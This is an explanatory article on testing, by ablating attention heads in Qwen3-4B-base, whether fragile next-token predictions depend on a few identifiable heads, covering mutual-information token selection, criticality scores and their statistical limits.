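# Ablating critical attention heads to test whether a language model's fragility is localised

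## What the test asks

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it scores every token in its vocabulary, and under greedy decoding, the simplest way of generating text, the token with the highest score comes next. Some predictions are fragile, meaning that a small disturbance to the computation inside the model puts a different token first. Head ablation is one way to find where in the model this fragility lies. The experimenter switches off a few attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier words to the current one, and checks whether the prediction changes. If switching off two or three particular heads changes the prediction but switching off any other two or three does not, the fragility is localised in those heads.

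Kim, Ji and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind in *Attention-Path Fragility as an Uncertainty Signal in Large Language Models*. They wanted to detect wrong answers that a model gives with high confidence, which can't be identified from the scores alone. They proposed that some of these answers depend on a single route through the attention heads, and that switching heads off would reveal which ones.

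### How a transformer layer works

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. The model turns each token of text into a vector (a long list of numbers) and passes it up through the stack. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the original token vector plus the output of every layer below, so later layers can use whatever an earlier layer added unless a layer in between cancels it.

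A layer has two parts, an attention part and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that works on each position in the text separately. Only the attention part moves information between positions. It consists of heads that compute in parallel, 32 of them per layer in the models that Kim and colleagues used. For the current position a head computes a query vector, and for every position up to and including the current one it computes a key vector and a value vector. The match between query and keys determines how much weight each position gets, and the head's result is the weighted average of the values:

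$$\text{head}_h = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{Q_h K_h^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right) V_h$$

Here $d_h$ is the number of entries in each of the head's query and key vectors, and softmax turns any list of scores into positive numbers that add up to one. If a head puts almost all its weight on the word "garden" twenty words back, its output is close to the value vector of "garden".

The layer then joins the results of all its heads end to end, multiplies the long vector by a matrix $W_O$, the output projection, and adds the product to the residual stream. This looks as though it stirs the heads together beyond separation. It does not, as Elhage and colleagues show by cutting the matrix into one block per head. With $r_h$ for the result of head $h$,

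$$W_O \begin{bmatrix} r_1 \\ r_2 \\ \vdots \end{bmatrix} = \sum_h W_O^{h}\, r_h$$

Each attention head in a layer adds its own term to a sum, so an experimenter can delete one term without changing the other heads in that layer. The layers above then compute something different because they receive a different residual stream.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream at the current position by the unembedding matrix, which yields one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) writes out the calculation for a model with a single layer and no MLP, where the logit of token $t$ is the product of the stream and the matrix column for $t$. The stream is a sum, so each head in this model adds a definite amount to each logit, and removing the head subtracts that amount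 (ignoring normalisation steps). In a model with 36 layers and an MLP in each, the effect of removing a head can't be calculated this way, so one has to run the model again without it.

### Ablation, flips and two measures of doubt

Ablation removes a component's contribution during a forward pass (one run of the model from input to scores) without changing the weights. *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (Michel, Levy and Neubig, 2019) multiplies each head's term in the sum of head outputs by a variable $\xi_h$, which is 1 for a head in normal use and 0 for a removed head. A common alternative to zeroing a head's output is to replace it with its average over a dataset. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026), a review of the method, explains that zeroing can push the later layers into states that never occur in normal use, and that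 using the average reduces this risk.

A flip occurs when the most probable next token after the ablation differs from the one before it. Whether a given ablation causes a flip depends partly on how close the contest was to begin with. Take an invented case in which a story leaves the model to say where John is, and only three tokens have any chance:

| Next token | Logit, uncertain case | Probability | Logit, certain case | Probability |
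|---|---|---|---|---|
| garden | 2.0 | 0.574 | 6.0 | 0.987 |
| bedroom | 1.5 | 0.348 | 1.5 | 0.011 |
| kitchen | 0.0 | 0.078 | 0.0 | 0.002 |

The probabilities come from the logits $\ell_i$ by softmax, $p_i = e^{\ell_i} / \sum_j e^{\ell_j}$. The logit margin, the gap between the two highest logits, is 0.5 in the uncertain case and 4.5 in the certain one. Whether ablating a head flips the prediction depends on this margin as well as on the head's effect. Suppose the ablation lowers the logit of "garden" by 0.7 in both cases and changes nothing else. In the uncertain case, "garden" falls to 1.3, below "bedroom", so the prediction flips. In the certain case, "garden" still leads by 3.8, so the prediction stays the same.

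Entropy measures how widely the whole distribution spreads:

$$H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

Entropy computed with natural logarithms is measured in nats. The uncertain case has an entropy of about 0.88 nats and the certain one about 0.08; an even three-way split would have $\log 3$, or about 1.10. Entropy and margin often move together, but not always. An even split between two tokens has a margin of zero and an entropy of only 0.69 nats. A distribution that gives one token 30% and spreads the rest evenly over 700 others has an entropy of about 5.2 nats, but its leading token has a margin of 5.7 and would be hard to displace. Kim and colleagues sorted their tokens by a third quantity, mutual information, which reflects how much the predictions of randomly masked copies of the model disagree.

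### Where the question came from

In 2019, Michel and colleagues tested how many attention heads a transformer could do without. They switched off heads one at a time in an English–French translation model and in BERT, a language model they had tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Most removals had little effect. Of the 96 self-attention heads in the translation model's encoder, which processes the source sentence, only eight changed translation quality by a statistically significant amount when removed, and four of those eight removals improved it. Most layers needed only one head, but there were exceptions. In the worst case, reducing a layer to one head lowered the translation model's BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, by more than 13 points from 36. When they removed heads from across the whole model, starting with the least important, they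 could take out about 20% of the heads in the translation model and 40% in BERT before performance fell sharply.

In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019), Voita, Talbot and colleagues gave each encoder head in an English–Russian translation model a gate, then continued training with a penalty for open gates. This shut off 38 of the 48 encoder heads and lowered the BLEU score by only 0.15. The heads that survived longest had recognisable functions, such as attending to the neighbouring word or linking a verb to its object. The number is more striking than those of Michel and colleagues, but it measures how few heads a model can learn to manage with, not how many were idle in the original model. The encoder's weights kept changing while the gates closed, and Voita and colleagues saw some functions move to the remaining heads.

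Other work seemed to suggest the opposite, because it tied particular behaviours to particular heads. Elhage and colleagues studied very small transformers, with at most two layers and no MLPs, and found heads that continue a pattern from earlier in the text, which they named induction heads. Kadem and Zheng recount that Wang and colleagues (2023) then traced the set of heads that GPT-2, a full language model, uses to identify the indirect object of a sentence. Kim and colleagues cite studies in which a single head could switch a model's answer between information in the supplied text and information the model had memorised.

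The two lines of research conflict less than they seem to. The pruning studies measured average performance over a test set, and removing a head that decides one token in every few hundred can leave that average almost unchanged. Michel and colleagues faced a similar problem when ranking heads. They had to average the absolute size of each head's effect, because large positive and negative effects on different examples would otherwise have cancelled out. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) reports that later research also found that a head's effect can depend on the context. In the toy model of *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026), spare heads exist alongside specialists, and pruning could remove all but roughly one head per hidden feature of the data before performance suffered. This result doesn't establish anything about large models, but it makes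 it reasonable to ask about single predictions, which the 2019 averages could not address.

### The test in outline

Kim and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-4B-base, an open model with 36 layers, using the first 500 examples from each of four question-answering benchmarks. In CoQA, SQuAD and BabiQA, the questions are grounded, meaning that the answer is in a text supplied with the question. In TriviaQA, the questions are parametric, so the model has to answer from what it stored in training. The model generated its answers with greedy decoding, and the researchers studied one layer, about 60% of the way through the model. From each benchmark they picked the 200 generated tokens with the highest mutual information and the 200 with the lowest. For each token, they ranked the layer's 32 heads by criticality, an estimate of how much that token's prediction depends on each head. They then ablated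 the top one, two, four, eight and sixteen heads and counted how often the prediction flipped. The reasoning is that redundant heads carry the same information, so a well-supported prediction should survive the loss of a few, while a prediction that depends on one route should not.

### Three things "localised" can mean

Kim and colleagues describe the fragility as "head borne" and "carried by identifiable critical heads". These phrases can express at least three different claims, and evidence that establishes one may not settle the others.

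- **(a)** The fragility passes through attention heads at all.
- **(b)** Each fragile token depends on a few heads, which may differ from token to token.
- **(c)** The same few heads carry the fragility across the model.

A flip after a head ablation supports claim (a) only in the weak sense that the ablated heads evidently contributed something to the prediction. A token with a margin of 0.5 would probably flip under many kinds of interference, including damage to the layer's MLP. Stronger support for (a) would require showing that disturbing the heads flips fragile predictions more often than an equally strong disturbance of something else in the same layer. Kim and colleagues accept this standard for their own hypothesis, which they say fails if matched perturbations of non-attention components reproduce the signal.

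Testing claim (b) requires a comparison among heads. The experimenter ablates the two heads that rank highest for a token, then restores them and ablates two others from the same layer as a matched control. If ablating the top two flips the token far more often, the token depends on those heads in particular. If ablating any two heads flips it about as often, the ranking is uninformative and the token is just easy to flip. The number of heads also matters, because a token that flips only after sixteen of the layer's 32 heads are ablated does not depend on "a few".

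Testing claim (c) requires evidence about which heads appear on the lists. Imagine 200 fragile tokens, each dependent on exactly two of the 32 heads. If the dependence is spread evenly across the heads, each head appears on about 12 or 13 lists, so claim (b) is true of every token but claim (c) is false. If the same two heads appear on all 200 lists, both claims are true, at least for that layer. A stricter test would choose the set of heads using one batch of tokens and ablate the same set on a new batch. Michel and colleagues did something similar in 2019, when they repeated their single-head removals on a second dataset for each model. The effects of removing each head correlated above 0.5 between the two datasets, and the most influential heads tended to be the same. This is the right kind of evidence for (c), but it concerns average performance in translation and sentence judgement,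 not the fragility of single tokens. Kim and colleagues ablated only 32 of the model's 1,152 heads, so even a perfect overlap between the lists would establish (c) for only one layer.

The claims grow stronger from (a) to (c). If the same few heads carry the fragility of every token, then each token depends on a few heads, and the fragility passes through heads. The reverse implications do not hold. For all three claims, as Kadem and Zheng point out, ablation mainly tests whether a component is necessary, not whether it is sufficient. A flip can therefore show that the prediction needed a head without showing that the head produced the prediction by itself.

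How an engineer could use the result depends on which claim holds. If (c) is true, the engineer could monitor a handful of known heads or try to retrain them. If only (b) is true, the engineer must find the handful afresh for every token, which takes many extra runs of the model. If the evidence supports only (a), there is no handful to find, and the engineer would learn about as much from switching off heads at random as from targeting particular ones.

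## Choosing the uncertain and the certain tokens

Testing any of these claims requires one group of tokens the model is uncertain about and another it is certain about. Kim and colleagues sort the tokens by how much the model's predictions vary when random attention heads are turned off.

### Masking heads at random

The model first writes an answer with greedy decoding. The researchers then run the model over the question and this fixed answer many times, each time with a different random set of heads switched off in one layer. At each position in the answer, they record the model's probabilities for the next token, given the question and the original answer up to that point. Every run uses the same earlier words, so any difference between two runs comes from which heads are switched off.

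For each copy $s$ and each of the layer's 32 heads $h$, the researchers draw a random bit:

$$m_h^{(s)} \sim \text{Bernoulli}(1-p), \qquad p = 0.15$$

The bit is 0 with probability 0.15, which switches the head off, and 1 otherwise, so a copy loses 4.8 heads on average. The mask multiplies each head's output just before the output projection, so a head that is switched off still attends to the same positions but contributes nothing. The researchers do not scale up the remaining heads to compensate, which makes the layer's attention output smaller on average. This average reduction is the same in all copies, so it does not by itself make them disagree.

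No mask affects the 22 layers below the masked layer, so the model computes them once and reruns only the remaining 14 layers for each copy. As a result, 40 copies take about 16 times as much computation as one ordinary pass, not 40 times. Kim and colleagues tried depths of 60, 70, 80 and 90%, because earlier work had placed the copying of information from the context in the middle and later-middle layers. They chose 60%, where their uncertainty score best separated wrong answers from right ones overall. That is a sensible way to tune a score, but it does not establish that fragile predictions depend on this layer more than on others.

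Kim and colleagues chose the mask rate and the number of copies to satisfy two constraints. First, each head should be masked at least once, because otherwise its influence can't be measured. With a mask rate of 0.15 and 40 copies, the probability that a given head is never masked is $0.85^{40}$, or about 0.0015, so the chance of missing any of the 32 heads is at most about 5%. Second, a layer may stop working if too many of its heads are masked at once. They wanted to mask no more than eight, a quarter of the layer, and a rate of 0.15 keeps at least 95% of copies within that limit. They used 40 copies for their uncertainty score but 300 for the analysis of individual heads, where they needed less noisy estimates.

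### From disagreement to mutual information

Let $p_t^{(s)}$ be the next-token distribution of copy $s$ at position $t$, and let $\bar{p}_t$ be the average of these distributions over all $S$ copies. The mutual information (MI) of the token is

$$\mathrm{MI}_t = H(\bar{p}_t) - \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} H\left(p_t^{(s)}\right)$$

The first term is the entropy of the averaged prediction, and the second is the average entropy of the individual predictions. If all copies make the same prediction, the two terms are equal, so MI is zero. If the copies are confident but favour different tokens, the averaged prediction is spread out while the individual predictions are not, so MI is large.

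The formula comes from research on choosing training data. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, wanted to find the examples whose labels would teach a model most. They looked for inputs on which the model is uncertain overall, even though each plausible setting of its parameters gives a confident answer. They argued that choosing by entropy alone can repeatedly select inputs that are just noisy, where another label teaches the model little.

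Three invented cases illustrate the difference. In each, only "garden" or "bedroom" can come next, and the prediction is a pair of probabilities in that order.

| Predictions of the masked copies | Entropy of the average (nats) | Average of the entropies (nats) | MI (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy (0.9, 0.1), one copy (0.1, 0.9) | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| Two copies, both (0.5, 0.5) | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
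| 34 copies (0.98, 0.02), six copies (0.1, 0.9) | 0.43 | 0.13 | 0.29 |

In the second row, each copy is more uncertain than either copy in the first row, yet MI is zero because the probabilities of the two words don't depend on which heads are on. *TokUR* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives a natural example of this kind of uncertainty, a request to name a city in the UK, which has many correct answers however well a model is trained.

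The third row describes a prediction that depends on a single head. With all heads on, the model gives "garden" a probability of 0.98, and the entropy is only 0.10 nats, so an experimenter who looked at entropy alone would classify the token as certain. A mask rate of 0.15 removes the head in about six of 40 copies, and those copies predict "bedroom" instead. In principle, then, a prediction can be fragile or robust whether its entropy is high or low.

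The same quantity has a second form:

$$\mathrm{MI}_t = \frac{D_1 + D_2 + \dots + D_S}{S}, \qquad D_s = \sum_i p_t^{(s)}(i)\, \log\frac{p_t^{(s)}(i)}{\bar{p}_t(i)}$$

Here $D_s$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of copy $s$ from the average. It measures how far the copy's distribution is from the averaged one and is zero only if the two are identical. In the first row of the table, each copy has a divergence of $0.9\log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1\log(0.1/0.5)$, about 0.37, so the average is also about 0.37. This form gives each mask its own divergence, which is later used to rank the heads.

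For Kim and colleagues, a high-MI token is one on which the masked copies disagree. Many researchers read more into MI than this. Zhang, Shi and colleagues, for example, split a token's total uncertainty into an aleatoric part, which comes from the data and which no amount of further training would remove, and an epistemic part, which comes from the model's ignorance and equals the MI. Kim and colleagues do not make this split, because others have raised formal objections to it, so "uncertain" in their ablation results does not mean "the model lacks the knowledge".

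### Keeping 64 candidates

The vocabulary has more than 150,000 tokens, and calculating entropy over all of them for every copy and position would take too much compute. Kim and colleagues therefore take the 64 most probable tokens from each copy, combine these lists, and put the remaining probability into a single "tail" bucket. They calculate the probabilities over the full vocabulary before cutting the list, so the cut does not inflate the probabilities of the tokens that stay.

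How much this loses depends on the benchmark. Among the tenth of tokens with the highest MI, the top 64 candidates hold 95.5% of the probability on CoQA, 98.1% on BabiQA and 98.7% on SQuAD, but only 77.3% on TriviaQA, where the model has to recall a name and many names are possible. Merging tokens into a bucket can only lower MI, because it removes any disagreement among them, so the MI values of the most uncertain TriviaQA tokens are probably too low. Kim and colleagues found that the relative order of the tokens held up when they changed the number of candidates, and the selection of the two groups depends only on that order.

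### How far MI and entropy part in practice

On CoQA the two measures turn out to be close companions. Kim and colleagues report a Spearman correlation of around 0.9 between a token's MI and the entropy of its ordinary, unmasked prediction. (Spearman's coefficient compares rankings, and 1 means that the two orders are identical.)

Part of the reason is mathematical. Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, note that MI can never exceed the entropy of the averaged prediction, because the term subtracted from that entropy is never negative. If the average is nearly certain, MI must be close to zero. This limit applies to the average over copies, not the unmasked prediction, and the two can differ, as in the third row of the table (0.43 nats against 0.10). However, Kim and colleagues found that the two entropies rank their data almost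 identically, with correlations between 0.967 and 0.995 on the three benchmarks where they compared them, so tokens like the one in the third row are probably uncommon.

Entropy also tends to raise MI, because the same change in logits shifts the probabilities more when the top tokens are close. Suppose one mask raises the logit margin between two tokens by 0.7 and another lowers it by 0.7. If the tokens started level, the two masked copies have an MI of about 0.058 nats. If the leader started 4.5 ahead, the MI is only about 0.003 nats. The masks change the margin by the same amount in both cases, but MI is about twenty times higher in the first. The high-MI and low-MI groups will therefore also differ in margin, and any control has to account for that difference.

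In the tenth of tokens with the lowest MI, the most likely candidate has more than 99% of the probability on every benchmark, so "low-MI" in this test nearly always means that the model is almost certain of the next token.

A second difficulty with the selection is that MI is computed by switching off heads in the same layer where the researchers later ablate them. A low-MI token's probabilities have therefore already hardly changed under hundreds of random masks, most of which removed several heads. If few of these tokens flip in the ablation, that partly follows from how they were chosen. The ablation can still add information about high-MI tokens, because it removes particular heads instead of random ones.

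### The benchmarks and the two groups

The "base" in Qwen3-4B-base means that the model's developers trained it to continue text but did not tune it to follow instructions. Kim and colleagues chose base models because instruction tuning changes what the attention heads do, which would complicate the analysis. The results may therefore not carry over to the tuned models that most people use.

The prompts look quite different from one benchmark to the next:

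- CoQA supplies a story and a question about it. In one example the story introduces a white kitten called Cotton and the question is what colour Cotton was.
- SQuAD supplies a factual passage that contains the answer word for word, such as a paragraph on Super Bowl 50 with a question about which team represented the AFC.
- BabiQA is artificial. It gives a few sentences about people moving between rooms and asks where one of them is. The prompt includes one solved example and tells the model to answer with the name of the location.
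- TriviaQA, in the closed-book version used here, supplies five solved examples but no passage. To say who was behind The Chipmunks, the model has to know that it was David Seville.

CoQA has the longest inputs, with a median of 490 tokens against fewer than 190 for the others. The first 500 examples of each benchmark yield very different numbers of generated tokens, so a group of 200 is a much larger share of the total on some benchmarks than on others:

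| Benchmark | Generated tokens | Tokens per answer | Share of tokens in each group of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 2,780 | 5.6 | 7.2% |
| SQuAD | 7,374 | 14.7 | 2.7% |
| BabiQA | 1,089 | 2.2 | 18.4% |
| TriviaQA | 2,027 | 4.1 | 9.9% |

Because these shares differ, flip rates are not strictly comparable between benchmarks. The high-MI group contains only the most extreme tokens on SQuAD, but almost the top fifth of the ranking on BabiQA. If tokens with higher MI flip more easily, the BabiQA group has a lower flip rate than a group as selective as SQuAD's would have. Taking the top 2.7% on BabiQA would leave only about 30 tokens.

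The BabiQA group probably has low MI in absolute terms too. Kim and colleagues give an average MI of 0.016 nats per token for this model on the full benchmark. If the first 500 examples have the same average, the 200 highest tokens can't average more than about 0.09 nats, even if all the others have an MI of zero. An experimenter could instead take the top 5% of tokens from each dataset, which would give 139 on CoQA, 369 on SQuAD, 54 on BabiQA and 101 on TriviaQA, or include every token above a fixed MI. An equal share would make the groups equally selective but not equally unstable under masking, and a fixed threshold would do the reverse.

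The 200 tokens are also not independent, since several may come from one answer and several answers may come from one story. The full CoQA set has about 8,000 questions on 499 stories, or roughly 16 per story. If the first 500 questions follow the order of the dataset, they cover only about 30 stories, so a few unusual stories could considerably affect the result. Calculating error bars for the flip rates would require resampling whole stories rather than single tokens.

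Finally, the two groups leave out tokens with intermediate MI. On SQuAD they contain 400 of 7,374 tokens, so they leave about 95% untested under ablation. Comparing the extremes is an efficient way to find out whether there is a difference at all, but it doesn't show whether the flip rate climbs steadily with MI or jumps near the top.

### Other ways to pick uncertain tokens

The simplest alternative is to choose tokens by the entropy of the unmasked prediction. This needs no masked copies, so it would remove the circularity of selecting tokens with head masks. But it would admit tokens like those in the second row of the first table, where the model is uncertain but the heads make no difference, and it would leave out confident predictions that depend on one head. On CoQA, given the correlation of 0.9, the two methods would probably choose many of the same tokens, so the useful comparison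 is between the tokens on which they differ. If tokens with high MI but low entropy flipped more often than those with high entropy but low MI, that would be good evidence that MI captures dependence on heads and not just near-ties between candidate tokens. Kim and colleagues report the ablation only for groups selected by MI.

One could also keep the MI formula and disturb the model differently. *Distilling What Matters* (2026) computes MI with dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network, using a rate of 0.1 for attention and keeping every dropout layer in the model active. Zhang, Shi and colleagues add small random noise to the weights of the attention layers. Either method would find tokens that are sensitive to disturbances across many layers. For some of these tokens, the sensitivity would presumably have little to do with the one layer that the test ablates, so the flip rate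 in the uncertain group could fall. That would be a harder and fairer test of whether this layer's heads matter.

Repeated sampling works on whole answers. In semantic entropy, one of the methods Kim and colleagues use for comparison, the model writes ten answers with some randomness, and the score is the entropy over groups of answers that mean the same. Unlike raw MI, this doesn't count "sleep" and "sleeping" as a disagreement. Kim and colleagues correct for such near-synonyms in their full uncertainty score, but they select the tokens for the ablation by raw MI, so some of their flips may replace a word with a variant of itself. However, semantic entropy produces only one score per answer, so the test would have to compare all the tokens in uncertain answers with all the tokens in certain ones, even though many tokens in an uncertain answer are predictable.

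Sampling can also work at the level of tokens, but each sample has to continue to the end of the text, because repeatedly drawing only the next token would just reproduce the probabilities that the model has already computed. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) proposes that exchanging one token for a probable alternative can change the whole outcome. In its example, a story that begins "Billy woke up in a" might be about a summer vacation, while one that begins "Billy woke up in the" might become science fiction. A group of such forking tokens would contain choices that affect the answer, whereas an MI group may contain choices between harmless variants. With forking tokens, the experimenter should also let the ablated model continue writing after each flip, and count changed answers as well as changed tokens.

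Attention-based scores disturb nothing. Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads*, noticed that certain heads pay less attention to the preceding token when the model produces a false statement. Their method, RAUQ, picks the head in each layer that attends most to the preceding token on average over the answer. It then computes a confidence $c_i$ for each token from the token's probability $P_i$, the head's attention $a_i$ to the token before, and the confidence of that earlier token:

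$$c_i = \alpha P_i + (1-\alpha)\, a_i\, c_{i-1}, \qquad c_1 = P_1$$

They set $\alpha$ to 0.2 for base models. The method adds less than 1% to the running time, while the sampling methods they compared it with add more than 400%.

RAUQ would group the tokens oddly, because it carries uncertainty over from one token to the next. Suppose the first token of an answer has a probability of 0.6, the second has a probability of 0.99, and the attention weight between them is 0.5. The first token gets a confidence of 0.6 and the second gets $0.2 \times 0.99 + 0.8 \times 0.5 \times 0.6$, or about 0.44, so the nearly certain token is scored as the less certain of the two. Vazhentsev and colleagues designed the score to judge whole answers, and there this makes sense, because a confident continuation of a doubtful start is still doubtful. In an ablation test, RAUQ would fill the uncertain group with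 tokens that have large margins and rarely flip. On BabiQA, up to 500 of the 1,089 tokens are also the first in their answer, and for those RAUQ is just the token's probability.

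## Ranking a token's attention heads

After sorting the tokens, Kim and colleagues give each head a criticality score for each token and remove the heads with the highest scores first. Trying every combination would be impractical, since a layer of 32 heads contains about 600 million different sets of sixteen.

### The criticality score

The score comes from the 300 masked passes and uses $D_s$, the divergence of pass $s$ from the average prediction. The criticality of head $h$ for the token is the average divergence of the passes in which the head is off, minus the average divergence of those in which it is on:

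$$\hat{\beta}_h = \operatorname{mean}\left(D_s : m_h^{(s)} = 0\right) - \operatorname{mean}\left(D_s : m_h^{(s)} = 1\right)$$

In the earlier invented example, a confident prediction of "garden" depends on one head. The six copies without that head each have a divergence of about 1.39 nats, and the 34 copies with it each have about 0.10, so the head's criticality is the difference, 1.29. A head that makes no difference is off in a few copies that have the critical head and a few that lack it, so its score is zero apart from chance.

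Each masked pass covers every token in the answer, so ranking the heads for all the tokens takes no more computation than ranking them for one. Together, the 300 passes take about 117 times as much computation as one ordinary pass.

### What the score averages over

Kim and colleagues call the score unbiased for the marginal effect of ablating the head. This follows from drawing each head's bit independently. Write $m_{-h}$ for the state of the other 31 heads. Because $m_{-h}$ has the same distribution whether head $h$ is on or off, the expected difference between the two groups of passes is

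$$\mathbb{E}\left[D \mid m_h=0\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[D \mid m_h=1\right] = \mathbb{E}_{m_{-h}}\left[D(0, m_{-h}) - D(1, m_{-h})\right]$$

The right-hand side is the effect of switching off head $h$ while leaving the others as they are, averaged over the random states of the others. If the masks had tended to switch off heads 3 and 7 together, head 3 would have received some of the credit for head 7. (The average prediction comes from the same 300 passes, which makes the result very slightly inexact.)

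This average doesn't exactly match what the ablation measures. When the experimenter removes a token's top head, the other 31 heads all stay on. In the masked passes, about 15% of the others are off too, or 4.65 heads on average. Head $h$ is off in about 45 of the 300 passes. The probability that the other 31 are all on is $0.85^{31}$, about 0.0065, so the expected number of passes in which only head $h$ is off is 0.3. The 300 passes therefore usually don't include the exact ablation that the score is supposed to predict.

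Criticality scores from the masked passes can pick out a backup pair of heads that single removals would miss. Suppose two heads carry the same information, and the prediction changes only if both are missing. Removing either head alone has no effect, but in the masked passes the second head is missing 15% of the time, so each head gets a criticality of 0.15 times the effect of losing both. However, the score doesn't distinguish such a pair from two heads with small separate effects.

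### How precise the scores are

With a mask rate of 0.15, a head is off in about 45 of the 300 passes and on in about 255. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the token's divergence across passes, the standard error of a score is roughly

$$\sigma \sqrt{\frac{1}{45} + \frac{1}{255}} \approx 0.16\,\sigma$$

With the 40 passes that Kim and colleagues use for their uncertainty score, it would be 0.44σ.

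The ranking selects the largest scores, so they should be compared with the largest score that noise alone would produce. If none of the 32 heads mattered and the errors were normally distributed, the highest score would on average be about two standard errors above zero, or 0.33σ. The real figure is probably somewhat higher, because divergences can't be negative and a few very large ones can dominate an average over 45 of them. An experimenter could measure it by shuffling the divergences among the masks and recomputing the scores.

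How serious this is depends on how many heads affect the divergence. If one head accounts for all the variance in divergence, its true score is 2.8σ, about 17 standard errors. If ten heads contribute equally and their effects add, each has a true score of about 0.89σ, still well above the noise. A head that accounts for only 1.4% of the variance has a true score of 0.33σ, no more than the highest score expected by chance among 32 heads with no effect.

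The ranking identifies the important heads more reliably than it orders them. The difference between two heads' scores has a standard error of about 0.23σ, so if their true scores differ by 0.1σ, they come out in the wrong order about a third of the time. This matters little because the heads are nearly equally important. If their true scores differ by 0.5σ, the chance of a wrong order is below 2%.

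Much of the noise in one head's score comes from the random states of the other heads. A regression on all 32 mask bits at once could remove some of it without running the model again. *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) uses a related method from compressed sensing to rank 1,152 heads by their effect on benchmark accuracy, using 200 random masks.

None of this makes the ranking worse just because a token has low MI. The divergences are tiny, but the noise shrinks in proportion. Rounding is a more plausible problem. *HydraHead* (2026), which ranks heads by their effect on retrieval, reports that a low-precision number format can make heads with different effects indistinguishable. This is worth checking for when ranking heads for tokens with more than 99% probability.

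### The limits on masking

Of the two constraints on the mask settings, the first, that every head should be off at least once, sets a minimum number of passes. For a layer of $H$ heads and a mask rate $p$, the chance of missing any head is at most $\delta$ if

$$S \ge \frac{\ln(H/\delta)}{-\ln(1-p)}$$

For 32 heads and $\delta = 0.05$, a mask rate of 0.10 would require 62 passes instead of the 40 needed at 0.15. Kim and colleagues earlier tried 16 passes at 0.10, which would leave an average of about six heads in the layer never masked. Using 300 passes easily meets the constraint, which guarantees that every head has a score but not that the score is accurate.

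The second constraint, that more than eight heads should rarely be off together, limits the mask rate. At 0.15, more than eight are off in about 4% of passes, or 12 of the 300. A higher rate would give more precise scores, because the two groups of passes would be closer in size. At a rate of 0.5, the standard error would fall from 0.16σ to about 0.12σ, but half the layer's heads would be off in a typical pass.

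Kim and colleagues take the limit of eight heads from the pruning studies of 2019. Those studies removed the least useful heads across whole models, some of them translation models, so they are only a loose guide to removing random heads from one layer of Qwen3-4B. Kim and colleagues argue that when more than eight heads are removed, a measurement reflects the general breakdown of the layer rather than dependence on particular paths. By that standard, the results for the top sixteen heads are weak evidence about which heads matter.

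### Why the best heads could flip more tokens

The ablation removes the $k$ heads with the highest estimated criticality, which may not be the $k$ heads most effective at flipping the prediction. Removing the most effective $k$ would flip every prediction that this ablation flips, and possibly others, so the measured flip rates are a lower bound on the rates for the most effective $k$.

Noise in the scores is one reason for the gap. It inflates the scores of the top-ranked heads but not the flip rates, since the ablation is a separate run with no random masks. A ranking error can only replace a more effective set of heads with a less effective one.

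A second reason, probably a larger one for tokens with small margins, is that criticality measures any change in the distribution, while a flip requires a change in a particular direction. Suppose the average prediction gives "garden" 0.55 and "bedroom" 0.45. Removing head A changes these to 0.45 and 0.55, which is a flip, but the divergence is only 0.02 nats. Removing head B changes them to 0.90 and 0.10, a divergence of 0.29 nats. Head B would rank far above head A, even though removing it increases the lead of "garden". To predict flips, an experimenter could use the same 300 passes to rank heads by how much removing each one reduces the logit margin.

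For small $k$, there is a more direct solution, which is to try everything:

| Heads removed | Possible sets in a layer of 32 | Cost of trying all, in ordinary passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 13 |
| 2 | 496 | 194 |
| 4 | 35,960 | about 14,000 |
| 8 | 10.5 million | about 4 million |

If the model again reruns only its top 14 layers, testing each head alone would take about a ninth of the compute used for the 300 masked passes, and testing every pair would take less than twice that used for the 300 passes. The experimenter could therefore replace the lower bound with the exact answer for one and two heads, but would have to do the same for the low-MI tokens to keep the comparison fair. For four or more heads, the experimenter would still need a ranking.

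### Other ways to rank heads

*Removing heads one at a time* is the oldest method and the easiest to interpret. It uses no random masks, so its scores have no sampling error. As Kadem and Zheng note, it takes one evaluation per head, which meant 144 for BERT and would mean 1,152 for all of Qwen3-4B. *HydraHead* reduces the number by first removing all the heads of a layer together, then testing individual heads only in the layers that pass this screen. *HydraHead* also warns in its appendix that single removals underestimate heads with backups, which make up for part of the loss. This is a problem for $k=2$, where a head and its backup may be a better choice than the two heads with the largest individual effects. It isn't a problem for $k=1$, because removing only a head with a perfect backup can't flip the token.

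*Gradient scores* need even less computation. The experimenter runs the model forwards once and backwards once to calculate, for every head, how fast the loss would change if that head's output became slightly weaker. Michel and colleagues used such scores in 2019 to decide the order in which to prune heads. Because a gradient describes the effect of a very small change, it may not predict the effect of removing a head entirely. If the prediction holds steady until a head has lost half its strength and then changes abruptly, the gradient at full strength does not reflect that change.

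The usual loss also makes tokens hard to compare. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) shows that the gradient of this loss shrinks in proportion to $1-p$ as the probability $p$ of the correct token approaches one. This affects all heads alike, so it need not change their order for one token, but tokens with low $p$ would dominate an average over many tokens. Taking the gradient of the logit margin instead would avoid this.

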